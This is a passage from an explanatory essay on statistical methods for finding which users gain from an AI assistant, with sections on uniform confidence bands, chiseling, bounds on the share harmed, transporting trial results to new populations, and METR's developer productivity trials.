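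The top 5 per cent gain the most per person, and serving the top half gives the highest value, but the top quarter is most likely to pass the test. The chance of passing depends on the average effect in the group multiplied by the square root of the share of users served, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size.

Spiess and Syrgkanis built on this observation with evidence-based policy learning, a method that searches for the group most likely to produce a statistically significant gain, rather than the group with the highest estimated value. In the table, that means turning away the next quarter of users, who would gain 0.4 points each on average. An operator who can't serve anyone without evidence may accept that loss. The operator still needs the evaluation data, because luck is part of why the chosen group looks likely to pass in the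 discovery data.

### Cross-fitting tests the algorithm

Cross-fitting uses every participant both to learn the rule and to test it. The analyst divides the participants into, say, five parts. She learns a rule from four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Then she averages the five results.

Cross-fitting can make the estimate much more precise. Imai reanalysed an American jobs programme, first training a causal forest on two-thirds of the workers and testing it on the rest. The 20 per cent of workers with the highest predicted gains earned an estimated $7,200 a year more because of the programme, with an interval from $1,200 to $13,200. Cross-fitting over three parts gave an estimate of $4,600, with an interval from $1,100 to $8,000. The second interval is 43 per cent narrower, about what one would expect from testing on three times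 as many people.

The same comparison shows how much the result of a single split can depend on luck. The fifth of workers with the lowest predicted gains appeared to gain $3,400 a year in the single split but to lose $3,700 under cross-fitting.

But each part of the data tests a different rule. Imai explains that the cross-fitted average measures how well the algorithm performs on average when trained on a sample of that size, not how well any specific rule performs. If three of the five rules select groups that gain 4 points and the other two select groups that lose 1, the average is +2, and with enough data its interval would lie entirely above zero. An operator who picked one of the five rules at random would still have a 40 per cent chance of harming the users she served. She would more likely retrain the algorithm on all the data, which would produce a sixth, untested rule.

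This would hardly matter if the five rules were nearly identical. Cheng and colleagues say that when the algorithm is stable in this sense, an analyst can validate a single group by cross-validation, which is closely related to cross-fitting. They add that stability is hard to ensure with complex algorithms or weak signals. Trials of AI assistance that search thirty characteristics for a modest reversal usually have both a complex algorithm and a weak signal.

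### Choosing the group's size after seeing the results

An analyst may trust a ranking of users without knowing which cut-off to use. With an ordinary data split, she must choose the cut-off before looking at the evaluation data. Li and Imai's method requires her to fix only the ranking in advance, so she can look at the evaluation results for every possible cut-off and then choose one.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail here because the analyst will tend to choose a cut-off where chance made the effect look better. In simulations that Imai presented in February 2026, separate intervals for each cut-off covered the true value in 84 to 87 per cent of trials with 100 participants, instead of the intended 95 per cent. With 2,500 participants, coverage fell to between 70 and 72 per cent, probably because a larger trial offers more cut-offs to choose from. Uniform confidence bands, whose limits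 hold for all cut-offs at once, kept coverage at 95 to 96 per cent.

Suppose we go down the ranking from the most promising participant to the least, keeping a running total of the scores that Kitagawa and Tetenov would give them. Each score is twice the participant's outcome, with a minus sign if she did not have the assistant. Dividing the total at any point by the number of people so far gives the estimated average effect among them. Each person adds some chance error, so the error in the total goes up and down like a random walk. A uniform band is a limit set high enough that this error stays below it all the way down the ranking in 95 per cent of trials.

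For the top share p of users, Li and Imai's lower limit is

Ψ̂(p) − [β₀√v(1) + β₁√v(p)] ÷ (p√n)

Here Ψ̂(p) is the estimated effect, n is the number of people in the evaluation data, and v(p) measures how much the scores vary between the top of the ranking and p. β₀ and β₁ set the height of the fence. To choose them, a computer simulates many random walks with the same pattern of variation as the trial, then picks the values that enclose the least area while 95 per cent of the walks stay below the fence.

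Dividing by p makes the band very wide for small groups. The analyst can choose the tightest band over the range of group sizes she cares about, such as groups of at least 5 per cent of users. In an example with 2,500 people that used an earlier version of the formulas, uniform bands were on average about 50 per cent wider than intervals for a single group fixed in advance.

Once the analyst has the band, she may choose the cut-off by any criterion. She can take the group with the highest lower limit, or the largest group whose lower limit is above zero. An operator who wants the highest guaranteed value can multiply each lower limit by the share of users served and pick the cut-off with the largest product. Li and Imai also derive bands for scores such as the PAPE, but those bands don't help here because they don't compare a rule with serving nobody.

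The method does not require a good ranking. If the ranking is poor, the lower limits will mostly stay below zero and the analyst will not select any users. But the ranking must not come from the outcomes in the evaluation data, so an analyst who learns it from the trial must still split the participants between learning and evaluation.

She can avoid the split if the ranking exists before the trial. Otis and colleagues had planned to sort the Kenyan business owners by past revenue and profit. With a uniform band, all 640 owners could serve as evaluation data, and the researchers could look for the best cut-off instead of dividing the owners at the median.

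### Cutting a group down from the outside

Chiseling, a method from Cheng and colleagues, lets the analyst keep learning from the data while she tests. It starts with the whole population as the candidate group and everyone's results hidden. The analyst may test the candidate group, which uses part of her 5 per cent error allowance. If the group passes, she reports it and stops. Otherwise, she shrinks the group, sees the results of the people removed, and uses those results to decide how to shrink it next.

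She can choose the cuts with any machine-learning method or her own judgement, as long as each cut depends only on data from people already outside the group. Suppose she begins by removing the least experienced users and finds that the older ones among them lost the most. She may then remove older users from the remaining group, but she may not first check whether they are losing too.

This restriction protects the test from the winner's curse, because a user's own result doesn't affect whether she stays in the group. The remaining users are still a random sample of all users who fit the group's description. Cheng and colleagues call such a group "untarnished".

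Chiseling saves data by searching with the results of people outside the final group, which could not have been used to test that group anyway. In the trial of 2,000 people, an even split uses 250 of the group's 500 members for the search, leaving only 250 for the test. Chiseling could, at best, find the same group from the 1,500 people outside it and test it on nearly all 500 members. That would raise the chance of detecting the gain from 66 per cent to nearly 90.

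The method falls short of that ideal for three reasons. At the start nobody is outside the group, so the analyst has to use prior knowledge or a small sample set aside for the purpose to decide whom to remove first. Each failed test also uses up some of the error allowance, so when the assistant is known to be harmful on average, she should not use any of it to test the whole population. Finally, the group can only shrink, so she cannot bring back people she removed by mistake.

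Chiseling also relies on the results of people outside the group to indicate something about the people inside it. The results of the least experienced users will help the analyst decide whom to exclude next if the effect improves steadily with experience, but not if only experts gain and everyone else loses equally. In the second case, she may exclude the wrong users and find no group that benefits, though the guarantee still holds.

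In a randomised trial, the guarantee is approximate and improves with the number of participants. It requires only mild limits on how extreme outcomes can be. Cheng and colleagues report that chiseling consistently found better groups than earlier methods with comparable guarantees, in simulations and in a reanalysis of a survey experiment.

### A prostate cancer trial, analysed twice

Li and Imai illustrate their bands with a trial that resembles the operator's problem. Doctors gave 125 men with late-stage prostate cancer 5 milligrams a day of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, and gave 127 others a placebo. The men on the drug lived 0.3 months less on average. But researchers understood how oestrogen slows prostate cancer and believed that some patients must have benefited, so many have searched the 252 records for them. One earlier search found a group that seemed to live 18 months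 longer on the drug, but it provided no statistical guarantee.

In February 2026 Imai presented an analysis that used 40 per cent of the patients for discovery and 60 per cent, or about 151 men, for evaluation. Three algorithms ranked the patients: a causal forest; Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add together many small trees; and LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors. For each ranking, Imai reported the group with the highest lower limit in a 90 per cent uniform confidence band.

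The causal forest did best. It selected the top 18.8 per cent of 151 patients, who appeared to live 27.2 months longer on the drug, with a lower limit of 4.45 months, even though the drug had failed on average. But this group contained only 28 men, about 14 on each treatment.

In November 2026 Li and Imai published a revision with corrected formulas and a fourth algorithm, a single causal tree.

| Algorithm | Share selected, February | Estimated gain, February | Lower limit, February | Lower limit, November |
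|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal forest | 18.8% | 27.2 months | +4.45 | −4.02 |
| BART | 32.2% | 18.1 months | +2.12 | +1.58 |
| Causal tree | – | – | – | +0.62 |
| LASSO | 91.2% | 1.35 months | −6.26 | no group found |

The causal forest went from the strongest result to one compatible with harm, on the same 252 patients.

The two analyses used different formulas, divided the patients differently, and fitted different algorithms. Li and Imai do not separate the effects of these differences, but the published figures allow some rough estimates.

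The November analysis evaluated the groups on half the patients, about 126 men rather than 151, which makes every estimate about 10 per cent less precise. In February the causal forest's lower limit was 22.75 months below its estimate, so a margin 10 per cent wider would have lowered the limit by about 2.2 months. The limit fell by 8.5 months. The smaller sample therefore explains perhaps a quarter of the drop and on its own would have left the limit above zero.

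The split of men between the two halves probably mattered more. In November the drug appeared to shorten survival in the evaluation half by 3.52 months on average, compared with 0.3 months in the whole trial, so it must have appeared to lengthen survival in the discovery half by about 3 months. In February, LASSO had selected 91 per cent of the evaluation patients, and they had appeared to gain 1.35 months. The November evaluation half was thus several months less favourable to the drug. A difference of that size is unremarkable, since even LASSO's very large group had a margin of 7.6 months in February, and chance can move the estimate for a group of 28 men much further.

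Dividing the men differently also changed the fitted algorithms. A causal forest trained on 126 men will rank patients differently from one trained on 101, so the two analyses probably tested different groups of men even when the algorithm had the same name.

One correction to the formulas accounts for the top fifth of patients in a trial not being exactly the top fifth of all patients. This adds uncertainty when the drug's effect varies within the selected group. Another accounts for the trial having fixed the number of men on the drug. If chance puts too many treated men near the top of the ranking, there must be too few near the bottom, so some of the errors cancel. This correction makes the bands tighter overall. The revision also replaces a worst-case bound on the uncertainty with an estimate of it. The new formulas could therefore raise or lower a limit.

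The BART result suggests that the new formulas were not the main cause. Li and Imai applied them to BART too, and its lower limit fell by only about half a month. If the formulas alone had lowered the causal forest's limit by 6 months, they should have lowered BART's by several months as well, unless a luckier fit offset the drop. The most likely explanation is that the new division and the new fit caused most of the causal forest's drop. Applying the November formulas to February's exact division and fitted models would settle the question.

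Two positive limits remain in the November column, but they do not establish that BART has found the patients who benefit, because Li and Imai calculated each band separately. A 90 per cent band covers every cut-off in one ranking but does not account for the analyst's choice among rankings. If the drug helped no group, the chance that at least one of the four algorithms produced a positive limit could be as high as 40 per cent.

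A Bonferroni correction would divide the 10 per cent error rate equally among the four algorithms, giving each 2.5 per cent. For bands like these, that would widen the margins by at least a fifth. BART's margin in February was 16 months. If it was similar in November, widening it by a fifth would lower BART's limit of +1.58 by 3 months, to below zero. The causal tree's limit of +0.62 would probably fall below zero too. In February, sharing the 10 per cent among three algorithms would have lowered the causal forest's limit from +4.45 to about zero or below.

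The analyst can avoid this penalty by naming one algorithm in advance, or by choosing among several using only the discovery data. An analyst who splits the data more than once also needs to avoid choosing a split by its result. Someone who tried both the February and November splits and published the better one would have reported a gain of at least 4.45 months.

The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out that some identifiable group lived longer on the drug. With 126 men to test on, the band is so wide that even a real gain of a year in a fifth of patients would usually go undetected. The bands also rely on a large-sample approximation, which may be inaccurate with only 14 men on each treatment.

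### What the 5 per cent does not cover

The guarantee concerns the average effect in a group, so the 250 users whom the questionnaire selects would count as a correct discovery even though the assistant harms 50 of them.

The guarantee also applies only to the population that the participants represent. Li and Imai assume that the trial draws people at random from the population in which the operator will use the rule. Volunteers in a four-week study may differ from paying customers in ways that change the effect, and recruiting more volunteers would make the estimate more precise without correcting for that difference. The guarantee can also fail if users affect one another's outcomes, as when pupils swap answers.

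Finally, the formulas apply only to the treatment that participants received. A doctor today can prescribe the same 5 milligrams of diethylstilbestrol that the prostate trial tested. But if an operator replaces the model behind an assistant after the trial, her selected users get a different treatment, which might harm them even if the original discovery was correct.

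## People harmed inside a group that gains

Some members of a group that gains on average may be worse off. A trial cannot show which ones, and it usually cannot show how many. When the outcome is a yes or no, though, an analyst can calculate the smallest and largest share of people the assistant might have harmed.

### How many people the assistant might harm

Suppose the assistant is a tutor for a professional exam. In a trial, 60 per cent of the selected group pass with the tutor and 50 per cent without it. Some candidates would pass either way and some would fail either way. The tutor helps those who would pass only with it and harms those who would pass only without it.

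Anyone the tutor harms would fail with it. Only 40 per cent of candidates fail with it, so it cannot harm more than 40 per cent. Those it harms would also pass without it, which gives a second ceiling of 50 per cent, but the lower ceiling is the one that matters. The smallest possible share is zero, because the whole 10-point gain could come from candidates who pass only with the tutor. If p₁ is the share who succeed with the assistant and p₀ the share who succeed without it, then

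max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

| Possible group | Pass either way | Fail either way | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest harmed | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Results with and without the tutor unrelated | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Most harmed | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% |

All three groups have pass rates of 60 and 50 per cent, so even a trial of a million candidates could not distinguish them. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial shows the spread of results in each condition, but not which results with and without the treatment belong to the same person. Dawid and Senn (2023) show in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that the two limits are equal only if everyone gets the same result in one of the conditions, for example if everyone passes with the tutor. They call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

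### How better information narrows the range

An analyst who knows more about the candidates can calculate the limits separately for each kind of person and average them, as Kallus proposes in *What's the Harm?* (2022). Suppose half the candidates did well on a pretest. Of these, 90 per cent pass with the tutor and 80 per cent without it, so it can harm at most 10 per cent of them. Of the other half, 30 per cent pass with it and 20 per cent without it, so it can harm at most 20 per cent. The upper limit for the whole group falls from 40 to 15 per cent.

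The tutor adds 10 points in both halves, so the pretest is useless for deciding whom to serve. But because the pretest predicts who will pass, it lowers the ceiling on how many students the tutor could have harmed. If nearly all students in a group pass with the tutor, or nearly all fail without it, the tutor can have harmed very few of them.

The floor rises above zero only if some identifiable kind of user does worse on average with the assistant. Kallus found such a case in a French experiment on unemployed people, who got counselling from either a public or a private service. Slightly more people found work within six months with public counselling. Without information about the job seekers, it was possible that switching from private to public counselling harmed nobody. When Kallus used the information that researchers had recorded about them beforehand, the floor rose above zero, even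 after allowing for chance, so some people must have been worse off with public counselling.

But an operator who can identify the groups that lose would not serve them. Kallus's formulas imply that for the groups that gain, the lower bound on the number of people harmed is again zero, so the same data can give an upper bound on that number but cannot prove that anyone is harmed.

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl suggested supplementing trial data with records of what people do when they are free to choose. In their invented trial of a drug for a deadly disease, 49 per cent of men survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, so the drug harms between 0 and 21 per cent. With the extra records, the share harmed is exactly 21 per cent. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) explain why in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. The figures imply that 30 per cent of the men would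 have declined the drug. It raises the death rate by 70 percentage points among these men and lowers it by 70 points among those who would have taken it. The harm therefore appears in an ordinary comparison of groups once the analyst groups the men by what they would have chosen. An operator could ask users about their choice at sign-up.

### Whether a harm should count for more than a missed benefit

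In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang apply the medical principle "do no harm" to choosing a rule for who gets a treatment. They let the decision-maker give extra weight to harm, and they assume that each person has a definite result with the treatment and a definite result without it.

Suppose an operator counts each harm double. Serving the exam candidates is then worthwhile only if the tutor helps more than twice as many people as it harms. The share it helps is 10 percentage points higher than the share it harms, so it must harm fewer than 10 per cent of them. The trial only establishes that the share harmed is between 0 and 40 per cent.

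One method that Ben-Michael and colleagues propose compares how much the operator could regret each decision. If she serves the candidates and the tutor helps 50 per cent but harms 40 per cent, the result, counting each harm twice, is 50 − (2 × 40), or −30. If she refuses and the tutor would have harmed nobody, she has given up only 10, so she should refuse. By this method, the pass rate with the tutor would have to reach 67 per cent before she served anyone.

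Dawid and Senn would serve the candidates, because 60 per cent pass with help and 50 per cent pass without it. They think a decision should depend only on the results people actually get, and that a pass is worth the same whoever gets it. Refusing would mean 100 fewer passes for every 1,000 candidates. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that when the outcome is survival, giving extra weight to harm generally means that more people die. They add that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked, because nobody learns which patients it saved from harm.

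Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a procedure in which doctors pass a catheter into the artery leading to the lungs. Among 5,735 intensive-care patients, the procedure seemed to raise deaths within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points, but doctors had chosen who got it, so the comparison is less reliable than a trial. When the researchers weighted harms and missed benefits equally, their rule still used the procedure for some patients. At worst, this rule would harm about 6 per cent of all patients and withhold the procedure from about 18 per cent whom it would have saved. When they gave harm more weight, the procedure was used less, and a rule that rarely used it had a higher expected death rate than the equally weighted rule.

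### Luck or a lasting difference between people

Whether it makes sense to refuse the exam candidates depends on why they pass or fail. Suppose luck plays a large part, and the tutor raises every candidate's chance of passing from 50 to 60 per cent. If a candidate's luck with the tutor is independent of her luck without it, 30 per cent of candidates would pass only with the tutor and 20 per cent only without it. Counting harms double gives 30 − (2 × 20) = −10, so the operator refuses them, even though the tutor would improve every candidate's chance of passing.

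Gelman and Mikhaeil (*Russian roulette*, 2024) make this objection with a player who can swap a one-in-six chance of death for a one-in-seven chance. If she weighs the harms of swapping twice as much as the benefits, she should keep the one-in-six chance, which is absurd.

Now suppose that luck plays no part. A fifth of candidates learn only by struggling through problems alone, and they fail if they have the tutor. Another 30 per cent need its explanations to pass. The trial results are the same as before, but the tutor now causes particular people to fail who would certainly have passed without it. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that extra weight on harm can be reasonable here. They suggest working out each person's chance of success under each option, and giving harm extra weight only when that chance falls. The operator would then serve the candidates if luck explained the results, and refuse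 if lasting differences between candidates did.

She cannot learn from the trial which explanation is right. Repeated measurements of the same person can help, as they did with the radiologists who read dozens of X-rays with and without AI, but most people don't take a professional exam often enough for that.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the extra weight on harm. They prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are defined over all of a person's possible results, not only the one that happens. They also apply the roulette odds to a judge who can release people or demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for 14 per cent of people and cause one for 12 per cent, but a judge might still reasonably prefer release.

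I see no obvious reason to treat the bail example as decisive, because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or wait in jail.

A judge who cared only about results could prefer release by counting that burden as a harm, and Koch and colleagues themselves note that a large enough harm leads to the same choice.

Counting harms can also produce circular rankings when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) compare tuberculosis treatments two at a time in an invented example. Strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics harm at least two-thirds of patients compared with no treatment. An operator choosing between two tutors and no tutor could also end up with a circular ranking. Koch and colleagues agree that comparing pairs can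 produce such rankings, and avoid them by considering a person's results under all the options together.

The answer also depends on whether the candidates already have the tutor. If they do, taking it away is the act that might harm them. An operator who gives double weight to harms caused by acting would keep the tutor, since withdrawing it always harms more people than it helps. She would still refuse to introduce a new tutor with the same pass rates.

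The argument for serving the candidates is stronger in the exam case. None of them knows beforehand whether the tutor will help or harm her, so each would do better to take a 60 per cent chance than a 50 per cent one. Giving extra weight to harm is easier to defend if the operator gives people no choice about using the tutor.

The two sides can sometimes reach the same decision without settling the principle. Watson and Beckers (2026) point out in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that a decision-maker does not need to know the exact share harmed, only that it is low enough. Someone who counts harms double needs the ceiling on that share to be below the average effect. In the trial with survival rates of 49 and 21 per cent, the ceiling is 21 per cent and the effect is 28 points, so both sides would use the drug. In the exam example, the pretest lowers the ceiling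 to 15 per cent, which is still above the effect of 10 points, but another good predictor of who passes might lower it enough.

Watson and Beckers also show how a modest assumption can help. In their version of the drug example, someone who gives harms triple weight needs the ceiling on the share of patients harmed to be below 14 per cent to justify treatment. Records of what patients chose lower the ceiling to 16 per cent. Assuming that the drug never reduces any patient's own chance of recovery lowers it to 11.5 per cent, which is low enough. The ceiling does not fall to zero because a patient whose chance improves can still be unlucky.

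### Rare, severe harms

A rare harm hardly changes an average, even if it is severe. For example, a medical assistant might wrongly reassure one user in every 1,000 that a heart attack is harmless. Suppose a selected group gains 2.6 points on average, and one member in 1,000 also suffers a catastrophe that the analyst scores as a loss of 100 points. The average falls by only 0.1, to 2.5. In a test on 250 people, with the same standard deviation of 10 as before, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a drop of 0.1 would go unnoticed. Many outcome measures would miss the catastrophe altogether, as a satisfaction score would if the user died.

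A trial of a few hundred people will probably not include a single case. If the harm strikes one user in 1,000, the chance that 300 users all escape it is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74 per cent. To find out how common the harm could still be after n users without a case, the analyst looks for the rate p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If no cases of harm appear in a sample of users, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 divided by the number of users. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no cases among 300 users, the upper limit is 1 per cent, or 10,000 people in every million users. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users without a case.

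Only people who had the assistant count towards n, and selecting a group makes n smaller. In the earlier trial of 2,000 people, the questionnaire selects 500, of whom 250 are in the evaluation data and about 125 have the assistant. If none of the 125 comes to severe harm, the upper limit is still 2.4 per cent. Including all 1,000 people who had the assistant would lower the limit to 0.3 per cent, but the analyst would have to assume that the harm is no more common in the selected group than in the others.

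The calculation also assumes that the researchers would have noticed any case of serious harm. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 28 of the 183 participants did not finish. People who were seriously harmed might have been especially likely to drop out, and three weeks may be too short for some harms to appear.

If the harm also happens to people who don't use the assistant, researchers need to compare its rates in the two groups. Suppose the assistant doubles the rate of some emergency from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. A trial needs about 23,500 people in each condition, or 47,000 altogether, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this increase. Kirk and colleagues' trial of AI relationships had 2,028 participants.

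Severe harms are often very rare without the assistant, which makes it easier to estimate how many the assistant causes. If an emergency happens to 0.3 per cent of users with the assistant and 0.1 per cent without it, the assistant must cause it for between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent of users, a far narrower range than for the exam. The dispute about unobservable harms also matters much less here, because even someone who looks only at actual results can give a death far more weight than a few points on a test. To give severe events that weight, the operator has to record them separately from the average, and keep recording them after the trial, when enough people use the assistant for rare harms to appear.

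## Whether a rule learned in a trial holds in real use

An operator's customers may be a different mix of people from the trial's participants, use a newer model, and keep using it for years rather than weeks. A group that truly gained in the trial may therefore lose in real use, even if the analyst made no mistake.

### Carrying an effect to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that estimates a treatment's effect at every age. New Yorkers are older on average, so the average effect there may be different. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can take the effects at each age from Los Angeles and average them using New York's ages. For an AI assistant, the same formula is

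average effect among customers = Σ τ(x) × P*(x)

Here τ(x) is the average effect in the trial on users with characteristics x, P*(x) is the share of customers with those characteristics, and Σ is the sum over all groups. Suppose the assistant's effect is −3 points for beginners and +2 for experienced users. If half the participants are beginners, the average effect in the trial is −0.5. If 80 per cent of customers are beginners, the average effect among customers is −2.0.

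The operator can estimate how the rule would perform in real use before serving any customers. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* that researchers need data on treatments and outcomes only from the trial. The only data they need from the new population are people's characteristics before treatment, which an operator can collect at sign-up.

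The analyst can also get the same answer by weighting the participants. To do this, the analyst pools them with a sample of customers and estimates p(x), the probability that a person in the pool with characteristics x came from the trial. The analyst then gives each participant a weight of (1 − p(x)) ÷ p(x). With 100 participants and 100 customers, the pool contains 50 beginners from the trial and 80 from the customer sample, so each beginner in the trial gets a weight of 1.6, and each experienced participant gets a weight of 0.4. The weighted average effect is again −2.0.

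Both methods rest on three conditions:

- The researchers have measured every effect modifier that differs between participants and customers.
- Every kind of customer appears in the trial. If nobody over 60 took part, p(x) is zero for that group and no weight can make up for it.
- Customers get the same treatment as participants did, and taking part in a trial does not itself change the outcome.

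Enrolling more participants cannot show that the first condition holds. Dahabreh and colleagues call the condition strong and untestable, and *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) relies on researchers' knowledge of the subject to judge it.

When all three conditions hold, a good rule stays good even if the mix of customers changes. Only the size of each group changes, not the effect on it, so an operator who served every group with a positive effect should keep serving those groups.

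### The same rule with fewer gainers

The first condition often fails because a measured characteristic is only a proxy for the one that matters. In another version of the Los Angeles example, researchers record people's language proficiency but not their age. Proficiency doesn't affect how people respond, but it is correlated with age, which does. A New Yorker with a given level of proficiency may be much older than an Angeleno with the same level, so the effect at that level can differ between the cities. Many answers to a sign-up questionnaire are proxies of this kind, and they become less reliable if customers answer falsely to get the assistant.

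In the example of 1,000 users, where 30 per cent gain 4 points and the rest lose 3, a rule that classifies 70 per cent of each group correctly brings a net gain of 210 points. If only 20 per cent of 1,000 customers are gainers and the rule is equally accurate, it selects 140 gainers, who gain 560 points, and 240 losers, who lose 720. That is a net loss of 160 points, so the operator would do better to serve nobody.

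| Share of gainers | Gainers served | Losers served | Net points | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 180 | +580 | 53% |
| 30% (the trial) | 210 | 210 | +210 | 64% |
| 25% | 175 | 225 | +25 | 69% |
| 20% | 140 | 240 | −160 | 75% |

The rule stops doing good once the share of gainers falls to about 24 per cent. That share could easily be six percentage points higher among a few hundred trial volunteers than among customers, particularly if people who expect to benefit are more likely to volunteer.

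Reweighting would not have revealed that the rule harms customers on average. The rule selects 42 per cent of participants and 38 per cent of customers. Selected participants gained 0.5 points on average, so the formula predicts a value of 0.38 × 0.5, or +0.19 points per customer. The true value is −0.16. Among selected customers, more people are harmed than helped, and the average effect is about −0.4 instead of +0.5.

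The fall from 42 to 38 per cent suggests that something has changed. But customers might be answering the questionnaire differently for reasons unrelated to how the assistant affects them, in which case the operator should not change the estimate for selected users. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about language proficiency. Two cities may differ in proficiency because their residents differ in age or because people learn languages earlier in one city, and the data look the same in both cases if nobody has recorded age.

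### METR's developer trials

Two trials by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, show how quickly a finding can go out of date. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. They worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

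Across 246 tasks, the work took 19 per cent longer with AI. The raw difference was 34 per cent, but the researchers adjusted it because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were somewhat harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts.

The programmers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economics specialists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and machine learning specialists 38 per cent. An operator therefore cannot identify the users who benefit from the assistant by asking them whether it helps.

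Screen recordings showed that with AI, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, which might suggest a rule of offering AI only for unfamiliar code. But the researchers examined 20 possible explanations with too little data to test them separately, and they warned against relying on any one result. They also cautioned that AI might speed up work on small new projects, and that later models might speed up these same programmers.

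*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
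|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from late 2025 are consistent with zero effect. The evidence for a change between the first two rows is stronger. If both rows give 95 per cent intervals from independent samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 40. The samples are not quite independent, because ten programmers were in both. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the change, since the tools, the programmers' experience, the tasks and the pay all differed.

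METR (2026) considers its new data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

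After the coin toss, some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, AI will look less useful than it was. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

The missing tasks violate the second condition for carrying a result over. If programmers never submit the tasks on which AI would save 18 hours, reweighting the tasks they do submit cannot make up for the gap. For example, if programmers hold back a fifth of their work, and AI would halve the time needed for that fifth but saves only 4 per cent on the rest, the true saving is about 13 per cent (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50), more than three times the trial's estimate. METR thinks AI probably does speed programmers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data only very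 weak evidence of the size of the change.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used the published data to look for differences between tasks and between programmers. AI reduced the time taken by 6 per cent overall. The reduction was 12 per cent on tasks where programmers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. The programmer who seemed to benefit most saved an estimated 25 per cent. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, partly because it made the difference larger, and reports no uncertainty intervals, so the gap between 12 and 5 per cent may be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it gives no reason to withhold AI from either kind of task, because both got faster.

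TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing data. If half the tasks and programmers were missing, and they resembled the ones AI helped most, the overall time saving would be about 20 per cent. This estimate is deliberately generous, because METR's figure of 30 to 50 per cent is the share of programmers who held back some tasks, and the share of tasks held back could be much smaller.

Asking people directly does not fill the gap. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first trial was under way in March 2025, and its programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The survey asked different people, and about value rather than speed, but METR also doubts the size of their estimates. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps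 because they remembered the trial.

An operator who acted on the first trial might have switched AI off for experienced programmers on large, mature projects. That would have saved the programmers time in the spring of 2025, but by the end of the year it may well have been slowing them down.

### Models change and users adapt

METR considered several new designs. Randomising programmers rather than tasks would stop people from holding back tasks, but would put off even more of those who refuse to work without AI. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone worked on the same task with AI and was randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that the others reached in eight.

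This design removes the main reasons for staying out of the trial, but it does not show whether either model is better than working without AI. It does show how much the treatment can change when an operator replaces one model with another. A stronger model may help every user more, or it may harm some users who gained from the weaker one. For example, a tutor that can solve only half of a pupil's homework leaves her the other half to practise on, but a stronger one may leave her nothing to practise on.

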